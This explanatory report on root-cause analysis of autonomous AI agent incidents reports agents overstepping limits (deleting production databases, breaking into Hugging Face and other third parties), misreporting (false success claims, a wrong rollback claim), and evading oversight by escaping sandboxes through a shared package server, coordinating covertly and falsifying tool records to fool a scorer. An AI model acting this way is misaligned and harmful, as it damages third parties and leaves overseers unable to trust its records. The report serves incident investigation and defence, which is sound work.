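# Root-cause analysis and post-mortems for failures of autonomous AI systems

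## What a post-mortem is for, and what changes when the system acts on its own

A post-mortem is a written analysis of what happened in an incident, why it happened, and what will change. Software companies have written them for years. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter from the company's handbook on running large services, says that a post-mortem should record the incident and its impact, what people did to contain it, its causes, and follow-up actions to prevent a recurrence. Google's teams commonly write one after any data loss and after any monitoring failure, which usually means that a person discovered the problem manually. Because the aim is prevention, and "You can't 'fix' people, but you can fix systems and processes," as the chapter puts it, a post-mortem that blames an engineer and changes nothing has failed.

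An incident is an event in which a system causes harm or breaks limits set to prevent harm. Official definitions differ on whether a broken limit counts when no harm follows. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that the OECD and the EU's AI Act count only harm that has occurred, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes near misses. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, covers some events before any harm occurs, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The wider definition is better for learning, because an agent that gets out of its test environment and then does nothing has exposed the same weakness as one that goes on to do damage.

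An agent is an AI model that chooses and carries out its own steps to complete a task, using tools such as a browser or a company's databases. An agent run is one agent's work on one task, from start to stop. The transcript records the run's inputs, written reasoning, tool calls and results. The model produces the written reasoning, called its chain of thought, before it acts or answers. This reasoning is valuable evidence, but Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) caution in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that it does not always faithfully describe what led to the action.

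Developers often run agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep an agent from reaching other systems. A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or of a system's state, saved at one moment. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the well-known example of an agent that kept collecting the same targets in a boat-racing game instead of finishing the race.

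### The deleted database

Suppose a small company asks an agent to delete old test accounts. The agent has credentials for both the live customer database and a test copy, mistakes the live database for the copy, and deletes the customers' records. The company then discovers that its nightly backup job stopped working months ago and that nobody had ever tried to restore from a backup.

The quickest correction is to revoke the agent's delete permission, which takes five minutes and which the company should do. This is a surface patch, a fix that closes the path one incident took but leaves its system-level causes in place. A system-level cause is a contributing factor in design, training, incentives or organisation that can produce many different incidents. To find one, the company has to ask why any agent could reach live data without a tested backup. Until it has an answer, the next loss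 may come from an agent that overwrites records instead of deleting them, a faulty update script or a tired engineer.

A contributing factor is a condition without which the incident would have been less likely or less severe. Aviation investigators use nearly the same definition, which comes from the international rules known as Annex 13. IFALPA's *Removal of “Causes” in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023), a position paper from the federation of airline pilots' associations, quotes it together with the proviso that identifying a factor does not assign fault. Both conditions in the database example meet the definition, since the loss would have been less likely without the delete permission and far less severe, though just as likely, with a working backup. The definition does not show which condition matters more for the future, so the company also has to consider how many other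 incidents each could produce. It also does not require a single "root cause", and engineers dispute whether such a thing exists.

Real companies have had very similar accidents. In July 2025 an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted data from a user's live production database. According to Fortune (2025), the agent told the user that a rollback would not work, and he recovered the data by hand. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced an automatic separation of development from production databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. These changes limit the damage any agent can do, whatever command it issues.

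Nine months later, PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses, suffered the same kind of loss. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes how a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database and its backups with a single call to the company's cloud provider. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, reports a 30-hour outage. Because an agent can delete any backups it can reach, a backup needs to be out of its reach as well as tested.

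### What autonomy changes

Almost everything said so far would also apply if an ordinary program had deleted the records. But an ordinary program usually fails the same way again when given the same input, and engineers rely on this to confirm that they have found the fault. Agents are much less repeatable. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on a standard set of 500 software repair tasks, repeating each task ten times under identical settings. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% all five times. Setting the model's temperature to zero, which in theory removes the randomness from its choice of words, did not make results repeatable. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and these small differences grew into different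 strategies.

Those figures come from an agent built on a medium-sized open model. One built on a large open model was steadier, solving 76.2% of the tasks at least once in five attempts and 49.1% every time, so the exact numbers may not apply to stronger systems. But results still vary between runs. In October 2026, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran five agent configurations five times each on 108 professional tasks, and between 18% and 46% of the tasks moved between pass, partial and fail. An agent can also reach the same outcome through different sequences of actions, which, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), complicates auditing and changes the ways the agent can fail.

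When an agent fails only some of the time, a few clean reruns are weak evidence that a fix worked. Suppose an agent deletes live records in one run out of twenty, and the company applies a fix that does nothing. A single rerun will still come out clean 95% of the time, and twenty reruns in a row will all come out clean 36% of the time. It takes 59 reruns to bring the chance of an all-clean result below 5%.

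A surface patch also protects less against an agent than against ordinary software. A program that lacks a permission stops with an error message, whereas an agent may read the error and try something else. In the database example, an agent without delete permission might blank out the records, or hand the job to another program that still has the permission. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's agents broke out of their sandboxes and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Days before the break-in, OpenAI's security staff had blocked one known route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the shared package server, the internal software store that the sandboxed agents could all reach. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents had regained internet access by the day the rebuild was complete. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world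 incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a model that could not reach the fictional target of its exercise, scanned roughly 9,000 others, and broke into a real company's application before concluding that the target was real and stopping.

When a company stops one agent and starts another, it gets the same model with the same tendencies, whereas replacing a careless employee brings in a different person. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the Hugging Face attack on behalf of two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research. They counted 533 agents active on an unauthorised message board during the attack, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. That figure reflects both shared tendencies and persuasion, since the agents were reading one another's messages. Anthropic's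 cases are clearer evidence of shared tendencies. In four separate runs of one exercise, the same Claude model had trouble reaching its simulated target, found a real company with the same name, and attacked it.

Rare behaviour also becomes almost certain to occur when many copies of a system are running. Anthropic found its three incidents in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one run in 23,500, so reading a few hundred transcripts would almost certainly have missed them.

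Transcripts can be unreliable because an agent, unlike a pilot, may be able to edit the records used to judge it. In the Hugging Face incident, Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool records in roughly 7% of the transcripts they studied, where the agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. All the cases they detected were small tests, and the reasoning they saw was about fooling an automated scorer, not human investigators, but they could not rule out having missed subtler falsification. A more ordinary problem is that the agent's closing report on its own work can be wrong. Sediqin and colleagues confirmed false claims of success from every model they tested, though their method shows only that a claim was false, not whether the agent knew it. Replit's agent was also wrong about the rollback.

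Finally, part of the cause may lie in training, where there is no faulty line of code to correct. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. It found that the model had searched for hidden files and probed the limits of its tools more often as training went on, and that training had reinforced this behavior. The company says only that this "may have contributed" to what the model did later, and the outside investigators did not examine the question. Most firms rent their agents from a developer, so they cannot examine it either, and although they can fix their backups, they cannot change the model's dispositions.

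Experts disagree about how much weight to put on those dispositions. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, stresses that agents from several developers repeatedly acted in ways their operators had not authorised, which suggests a persistent problem that isn't limited to one company. Another expert in the same article objects that people built these agents to hack and put them in flawed or permissive environments, and that talk of rogue AI obscures those decisions. Both can be right about the same incident, so an investigator needs some way to distinguish the effects of the agents' dispositions from those of people's decisions.

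### System, contextual and cognitive factors

Ezell and colleagues offer a framework for investigating AI agent incidents. It adapts methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields, which trace an accident from the final error back through the conditions that allowed it. The framework sorts causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System and contextual factors give rise to the cognitive error, which is the cause closest to the harm.

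System factors are the features of an agent that stay the same wherever people use it. They include its training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding (the code that passes inputs to the model and carries out its tool calls). In the paper's example, OpenAI's GPT-4o model began to flatter its users after an update in April 2025. OpenAI suspected that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had combined to cause the problem. An investigator looking for system factors compares versions to find what changed, and checks whether other incidents with the same version show the same pattern.

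Contextual factors are specific to the deployment: the task definition, the tools, and the information available to the agent. In Anthropic's incidents, for example, the prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left the connection open, so Claude took real systems for parts of the exercise. The investigator's job is to compare the agent's instructions with its actual surroundings and check what its tools let it reach. Here that comparison explains much of what happened, but not all of it, because one of the three models recognised that its target was real and carried on.

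Cognitive errors are failures in the run itself, and the framework divides them into errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution. Ezell and colleagues imagine a coding assistant adding payments to a website. It might overlook an existing component, or fail to understand that a subscription means charging the customer every month. It might build its own card form when a safer one is available, or leave out error handling. To find such errors, the investigator looks through the transcript for the step where the run went wrong. Ezell and colleagues stress that the label describes an observable flaw in behaviour and doesn't assume a human-like mind.

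Finding the right step matters because the remedies differ. In the database example, a clearer label might have prevented the loss if the agent never noticed that it was connected to live data, but not if its chain of thought shows that it noticed and went ahead anyway. People outside the company often can't tell which happened. Ezell and colleagues tried their framework on EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. From public information they could suggest factors of all three kinds, but they could not establish whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden commands for a user's request or had recognised them and complied. They would have needed internal logs and reasoning traces to find out.

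The framework's categories overlap at the edges, and it allows a badly specified reward to count as either a system factor or a contextual one, depending on which leads to a useful correction. A more serious limit is that it barely covers the organisation around the agent. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, the aviation scheme cited as its model, has one level for supervision and another for the influence of the organisation as a whole, whereas this framework starts with the developer's training and design choices. It can account for the agent's mistake about which database it was in and the credentials that made the mistake possible, but it has no obvious category for the failure to check the backup for months.

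## A worked case: the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026

The Hugging Face incident ran for about ten weeks, from May, when one agent left a note for others, to July, when OpenAI realised that its agents had attacked another company. Three first-hand accounts cover it. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, describes the attack from the victim's side. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day that Wijk and colleagues published their outside investigation. OpenAI limited that investigation to 26 June to 13 July, so OpenAI is the only source for what happened inside the company before and after those dates.

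### The setting

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test called ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. In each task, the agent has to break into a target program and bring back a "flag", data proving it got in. Under the instructions, the agent must use one particular weakness, and any other route counts as a failure. Some of the tasks are probably impossible. According to Wijk and colleagues, the test's creators estimate that it is impossible to break into 30–40% of the targets through the specified weakness. OpenAI also found 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved.

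OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it ran the test without the safeguards that apply when customers use the models: classifiers (separate programs that detect and block hacking requests), standing instructions and automatic reviews of risky actions.

The sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet, but agents could install software from the shared package server, which ran JFrog's Artifactory. The server could go online to download packages, and many sandboxes used the same login for it. OpenAI meant agents in separate runs to work alone and offline, but both restrictions depended on a server that all of them could reach.

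The agents in the attack ran on two models. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. This model was about as large as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and only a few employees used it. The other 5% or so of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol itself, which is available to the public.

The main events were as follows, with all dates in UTC.

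| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first note asking other agents for help |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the shared package server |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the server |
| 4 July | Heavy agent activity knocks the server out |
| 6–7 July | OpenAI brings a rebuilt server online and resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and start a new message board |
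| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack, not knowing whose agents were behind it |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI recognises that its agents attacked Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

### From a missing file to an outage

The trouble started in ordinary training, on tasks unrelated to hacking. On 8 May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive, but it could not open them because its sandbox was offline. It tried to get online through the package server, failed, and left a file there in the process. Four days later, another agent could not find a protein database file it needed. It reasoned that some other agent might have the file and left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

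By 13 May other agents had come across notes like this one and were leaving their own. The login they used to install packages also let them write to the server, so they did not have to break in. OpenAI's list of events shows that an agent wrote a file there as early as 20 April, but the request of 12 May is the first message.

On 26 May, agents found a way to make the package server contact outside websites for them, partly by using information from the message board. The same day, agents that had limited web access through a different service found six Hugging Face access tokens exposed online. They used the tokens to create a repository on the site and set up a small program there that relayed their web requests. OpenAI has found no evidence that this activity was connected to the July attack, but its agents were using other people's Hugging Face credentials more than six weeks before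 the break-in. A team inside OpenAI noticed some of the messages and the forbidden internet access around this time, but the people who led the response to the July outage did not know what that team had seen.

A month later, on 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to the server and created their own administrator accounts. By 29 June they could run their own code on it. A security alert on 27 June led responders to the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. The test continued until late on 4 July, when the volume of agent activity made the server unavailable.

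OpenAI responded more fully after the outage. On 5 July its responders found the unauthorised accounts and code and took the server offline. They blocked the weakness that had allowed administrator access, reported it to JFrog and rebuilt the server. The rebuilt server was online at 01:16 on 6 July, according to the technical report, although OpenAI's shorter public account lists it under 8 July. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, an agent reached the public internet again. Agents had found a separate weakness that OpenAI did not know about.

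### The attack on Hugging Face

The rebuild had wiped the old message board, so the agents started a new one. Wijk and colleagues report that the new ExploitGym runs launched tens of thousands of agents. On the evening of 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task posted a request for help in a new place on the server. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined this board and exchanged over a thousand messages.

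On 9 July agents took control of an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company. This gave them a base outside OpenAI's network. The agents had inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about the test they were taking. On 10 July one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board, where any other agent could get them.

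At 04:38 on 11 July, the agents obtained confidential settings, including credentials, from a Hugging Face production server. At 16:07 an agent ran its first command on one of the company's workers, the machines that process datasets for the site. According to OpenAI, agents went from running code on a single worker to administrator-level control across several clusters, or groups of linked machines, in under 13 hours. In all, they ran code on 41 production workers, collected credentials for Hugging Face's databases, internal messaging, cloud accounts and private network, and downloaded four private code repositories. On 13 July an agent proposed a change to some of the company's private source code, but it never went into use.

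Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July, a small fraction of those OpenAI had launched. The count is probably a little low, because some agents also communicated in other places. The 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. On the afternoon of 11 July, around 60% of the board's traffic concerned Hugging Face. Activity fell sharply on 12 July, when a large share of the runs, including those of all the attack's main coordinators, ended at almost the same moment for reasons the investigators don't know.

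Hugging Face's own records show the same peak. Its interactive replay of the attack covers 17,613 logged actions, and 7,677 of them (44%) took place on 11 July, according to the daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

Those records begin at 02:28 on 9 July, two days before OpenAI's date for the break-in, because they include the agents' preparations on the Modal application. The two companies' timelines otherwise agree well. Hugging Face says the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside its infrastructure, and the last agent action it recorded was at 14:14 on 13 July. By OpenAI's account, the first Hugging Face server had exposed its settings 58 hours earlier.

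### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security signals from noise, flagged the intrusion, and the company cut off the agents' access on 13 July. It closed the weaknesses they had used to get in, rebuilt the affected machines and informed the police. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to "an autonomous AI agent system", but the company could not name the model behind it.

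OpenAI read the announcement as a customer, and on 17 July it asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected any OpenAI data. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) highlights this detail from a talk the company gave at the Black Hat security conference.

By then the agents had turned back to OpenAI's network. On 13 July they had regained administrator access to the package server, and the tests kept running for another six days. At 12:03 on 19 July OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert about unusual activity by accounts linked to the server. Less than three hours later, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and then gained administrator control of a research cluster. Some of these agents ran on a third model, also internal, which had recovered a key that earlier agents had left on the server. At 17:34 an agent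 solved its assigned challenge, and three minutes later, about five and a half hours after the alert, responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs.

The alert gave no indication that Hugging Face was involved. OpenAI's responders discovered the connection on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored with an outside service. They asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, two of which it had already replaced while cleaning up after the attack. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's package server and the same account at the outside service, because the two companies had been investigating the same incident separately. Also on 20 July, OpenAI blocked all runs of ExploitGym, disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. It announced its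 role on 21 July.

### What the incident left untouched

OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or the functioning or availability of its products. Agents tampered with a copy of a trusted program on the package server, but OpenAI found no evidence that anything ran the altered version. The application the agents hijacked on Modal belonged to a Modal customer, and Modal confirmed that its own platform was not compromised. The investigation found no sign of harm at the service where agents stored their files, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, beyond the use of one customer's account.

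Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with the public models, datasets and applications on its site, and it checked that the software it distributes was clean. Many other organisations download models from Hugging Face, so altered files could have spread the damage to them.

OpenAI's statement about customer data covers only its own customers. Its technical report shows that agents took some private data belonging to Hugging Face users, downloading a 731-megabyte file from one user's account and copying rows from a private dataset into a public one. When Hugging Face published its disclosure, it was still working out whether the attack had affected customer data. The outside investigators did not check OpenAI's statements, which fell outside their agreed scope.

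### Corrections and updates

OpenAI's account has changed several times. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the more capable of the two models as "pre-release", which suggested that customers would soon use it. A week later the company clarified that the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release.

The first statement also said that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most were trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they could already produce the flags but expected the scorer to reject them. Both explanations describe cheating, but an investigator who accepted the first would probably start with where the solutions were stored, while one who accepted the second would look at what the agents had read about the scoring.

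The largest revision concerns how many others the agents affected. On 28 July OpenAI reported that agents in the Hugging Face incident had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, and mentioned a few more accounts from other tests. The number grew as the company searched further back. On 7 September, *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026) reported another case, which OpenAI described as "misalignment", or behaviour at odds with what a model's developers intended.

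*OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) describes how OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties by late September. The company's summaries include agents that got around access controls or used exposed credentials. They also include "agent spam", OpenAI's term for material that agents post on other people's websites and that the owners may have to clean up. On 25 September OpenAI added that, before the new safeguards were in place, agents in its research environment had sent training and evaluation data to outside services, and that it was removing user images from hosting sites. Its August statement that customers' data was safe referred to the Hugging Face incident, so the statement does not cover everything OpenAI's agents did.

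OpenAI first treated the attack mainly as a security issue, according to *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page the company has updated since July. OpenAI now regards the break-in as one result of a wider problem, in which models resort to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. A security team that looks only for break-ins could easily miss an agent filling a stranger's wiki with notes.

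Other AI companies disclosed their own incidents after OpenAI did, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). The attack on Hugging Face remains the most severe case OpenAI has found involving its own models. As of late September, OpenAI was still reviewing its models' past activity and notifying those affected as it identified them, starting with cases where agents may have bypassed security controls or disrupted a service.

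## Recovering the evidence

Investigators reconstruct an agent incident from records that repairs can destroy. For example, OpenAI's rebuild of the shared package server wiped the agents' old message board. OpenAI has since quoted notes from before the rebuild, so some trace of them survived elsewhere, but investigators shouldn't have to depend on that. Stopping the harm still comes first, but responders can usually preserve the evidence too if they disconnect the machine or revoke its credentials, copy its disk and memory, and only then start repairs.

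Investigators next collect everything that bears on what the agents did. The transcripts are the main source, and they can be checked against network logs, which record the traffic that left the sandbox. Configuration files, such as permissions and network rules, show what the agents could reach. Investigators also need the exact version of the model, because a later version may behave differently. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the attack and barred its own researchers from using it. This was a reasonable precaution, but it meant Wijk and colleagues could not query the model.

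### What developers should keep

None of this is possible if the developer never stored the records. Ezell and colleagues list what developers should retain and give to investigators on request:

| Type of record | What to keep | What it helps establish |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | All inputs and outputs of the model and of the code around it, including written reasoning, with timestamps, locations, and identifiers for the user, session and component | What the agent saw, reasoned and did |
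| System documentation | Architecture, training methods and data, test results and safeguards, plus a log of changes for each version | Whether a recent change introduced the problem |
| Tool records | Actions the agent took or attempted, results, errors, instructions, how the agent got access, and the tool's state before, during and after | What the agent could reach, and what it changed |

They also want incident reports to give the model version and settings such as the random seed, so that investigators can rerun the incident. But agents vary from run to run, so a rerun only shows what the model tends to do, and investigators still need the original log to establish what happened in the incident.

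Complete logs contain private data and cost money to store, so Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping them for a default period and extending it if an investigation begins. They cite Anthropic, which in 2025 kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Thirty days can be too short if nobody notices the incident. OpenAI recognised its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack 69 days after the first note appeared on the package server. Under a 30-day limit, the transcript of the agent that wrote the note would have been deleted more than a month before then. Ezell and colleagues recommend longer storage where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, for example when an agent can spend a user's money.

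Insurers also want these records, to decide whether a policy covers a loss. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, argue that logs written at the time are hard to reconstruct or dispute afterwards. Without such logs, an insurer has little evidence beyond the customer's own account. Trout and colleagues also point out that some evidence may lie outside the company's systems. For instance, if hidden instructions on a web page diverted an agent, the page may have changed by the time anyone looks. A log that holds only the page's address is then of little use, so the company should save the text the agent read.

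### Putting events in order

Investigators have to put records from different machines on one clock before they can put the events in order. Times reported by people need particular care. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system for investigating faults in Volvo's driverless mining trucks. Staff often write the fault report after the truck has stopped, so the reported time can be several minutes late, but the analysis requires a time accurate to within a few seconds. The system therefore searches the truck's logs for the last moment of normal operation and the first error, converts both times to UTC, and concentrates on the period between them.

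OpenAI's transcripts were harder to work with because they gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct these with the time and computing power available. Wijk and colleagues looked for moments when an agent happened to see the real time, for example by running a command that prints the date, and filled in the times between them by counting steps. If an agent saw 10:00 at step 100 and 10:10 at step 200, they dated step 150 to 10:05. Many of the clock readings came from websites that the agents were not supposed to reach.

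To test the method, the investigators hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. This test somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster, and estimates are least reliable where known times are sparse. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and the reconstructed times were right to within a few minutes.

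Such errors hardly affect a day-by-day timeline, but they matter when deciding which agent did something first. For example, three agents seem to have falsified their tool records before the agent whose method later spread, but Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that the timestamps may be wrong.

### Linking effects to runs

A timeline shows that an event happened, but investigators still have to find the run that caused it. In the Hugging Face incident, the runs shared one login to the package server, so Wijk and colleagues could not tell from the login which run had written a message. They had to search the transcripts for the action that wrote it. A separate login for each run would have avoided much of this work.

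The investigators first had to establish what counted as a message. OpenAI's copy of the main message board, taken on 20 July, held about 20 million files and directories. Around 1.2 million of them began with a prefix that the agents used to mark their posts. Most of these were fragments, because agents had to cut files into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post them. After reassembly, the 1.2 million entries came to about 6,000 files, 63,000 messages and some items that the investigators could not classify, for a total of more than 70,000. A second count, from the transcripts, found about 110,000 messages. It was probably higher because it included many messages that agents had tried and failed to post.

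Linking effects to runs is harder when the evidence is split between organisations. Stolen credentials eventually connected OpenAI's records with Hugging Face's. OpenAI had outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, check its understanding of what the models had done in both networks. Hugging Face hired its own forensic specialists.

### Estimating what is missing

Wijk and colleagues began with about 80 transcripts and later had 285, then about 1,300. OpenAI had chosen the first 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's systems. When the investigators tried to trace a sample of messages to their authors, they realised that most of the relevant activity was missing. OpenAI then tried the same with about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack, and could trace only 25% of them to authors in those 285 transcripts.

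For the final set, OpenAI used a much simpler rule, taking every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the message board's address. Searching for signs of a known attack tends to find what investigators already know about. Wijk and colleagues did not learn that agents had succeeded in falsifying tool records until they had this broader set.

To estimate how complete this final set was, they drew 100 messages at random, leaving out files, and had an AI agent search every transcript for the action that wrote each one. It found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more, it found only the likely author or an author whose script had probably sent the message. One message remained unexplained. (The published breakdown adds to 101, so one of its smaller categories must be off by one.) Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for "well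 over 95%" of activity on the board.

The best single estimate from this sample is 99%, since the search found an author for 99 messages out of 100. To see how far off that could be, suppose the true coverage were exactly 95%. The chance of missing at most one author in 100 would then be

0.95^100 + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95^99 ≈ 0.037,

or about 3.7%. Coverage of 95% or less is therefore hard to reconcile with the result. Coverage of 97% is quite compatible with it, since it would produce a result at least this good 19% of the time. The standard 95% confidence interval runs from 94.6% to just under 100%. So the sample supports "over 95%", but only narrowly, and it is too small to establish the "well". To show with similar confidence that coverage exceeds 99%, the investigators would have needed about 300 messages without a single miss.

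An agent's transcript may be incomplete even when investigators find it. The search located the exact action for only 93 messages, which gives an interval of 86% to 97% for the share that can be located. The investigators themselves estimate that their transcripts contain a bit over 90% of the activity on the board.

Part of the gap comes from container resets. A container is the isolated environment in which an agent's software runs. A reset returned the container and the agent's memory to an earlier state, erasing the recent part of the transcript, but messages already on the board survived. Two of the sampled messages came from an agent that had lost its memory this way, and in its chain of thought it noticed messages it did not remember sending. Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets erased 3–4% of the agents' activity after the agents found the board. They first calculated 7.5% and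 considered it too high, but OpenAI redacted the reasons, so readers cannot check the adjustment.

The sample also has limits that a larger one would not remove. It covers only messages that were still on the main board when OpenAI copied it, so it excludes any that agents had deleted or sent by other routes. Agents that read the board without posting don't appear as authors. Because the investigators sampled messages rather than agents, agents that posted often counted for more. One percent of the messages is more than 600, which could have come from one agent or from a hundred that posted about six times each.

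Sampling is also likely to miss rare events. If one message in a thousand concerned a separate, undiscovered attack, a sample of 100 would contain none of those messages about 90% of the time.

Tracing errors can matter as much as sample size. In the earlier test, Wijk and colleagues traced only three of 15 messages about Hugging Face to their authors. OpenAI searched the same transcripts more thoroughly and traced six, which doubled the estimate. An AI agent told to keep trying can make the opposite mistake and match a message to the wrong author.

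### Records that agents can change

At least 96 transcripts, or 7%, contained falsified tool records. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because the automated search missed several cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board. The small tests that investigators found were easy to recognise. In one, a command that should have printed one word returned another. Setting up the tests also left visible traces in the transcript.

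More ambitious tampering might leave no trace. Wijk and colleagues doubt that it happened, because they would expect to see some cases between crude tests and perfect concealment and found none. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the agents would have improved gradually and left evidence along the way.

Many agents tried to alter the transcripts by editing log files inside their own sandboxes. This failed because a separate mechanism recorded the transcripts. Agents succeeded when they instead interfered with the software that carried out their commands and reported the results, because the transcripts then accurately recorded false reports.

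Developers should write records where the agent cannot reach them, preferably on a separate machine that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. They should also record each action where it takes effect. If a transcript shows a harmless command but the network log shows a large upload at the same moment, investigators know something is wrong.

The separate machine also needs its own credentials. By 19 July OpenAI's agents had administrator access to the cluster that ran the package server, and OpenAI copied the message board the next day. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to delete or edit messages but never saw an attempt succeed. They had no transcripts from the later break-in, so they could not rule out changes made then.

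### Using AI to investigate AI

Many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), far more than three people could read in six days on site. Wijk and colleagues gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided. They ran twelve searches across the full set, each for one type of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or trying to alert a human. In each search, the model picked out relevant passages and rated their importance. Another agent then read the highest-rated passages and a random selection and wrote a report, and the investigators checked what they could.

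The AI agents used in the investigation produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators did not have time to read much of the output from several searches. Some mistakes went unnoticed for a while. One agent left out a large amount of data when drawing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues believe that a competent human with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI.

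GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and labeled it to look like a routine test. The AI analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first may have *overstated* the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the agent's actions.

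GPT-5.6 Sol had also run some of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues didn't notice it lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident that they would have caught a lie. They worried in particular that reading about agents colluding might make the model more likely to collude.

These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. The number of messages on the board comes from server records that anyone with access can recount. The finding that agents rarely thought about deceiving humans is much less reliable, because it depends on GPT-5.6 Sol recognising such thoughts, and a model that interprets agents' reasoning charitably would miss them. Repeating that search with another developer's model would be a useful check.

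Safety filters can also block an investigation, because evidence of an attack closely resembles an attack. According to the software company Elastic, the guardrails on commercial models blocked Hugging Face's forensic material, so Hugging Face rebuilt its timeline with its own AI analysts. Wijk and colleagues encountered similar filters until OpenAI gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters. A company that plans to use AI in its investigations should arrange access to a model without these filters before it needs one.

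### Volvo's approach

The Volvo system starts with a short fault report and a recording of several gigabytes from the truck. If the report includes a theory about the cause, the system removes the theory and gives it to a single AI analyst, which looks for evidence for and against it. The other analysts see only a neutral description of what happened, so the theory cannot influence them.

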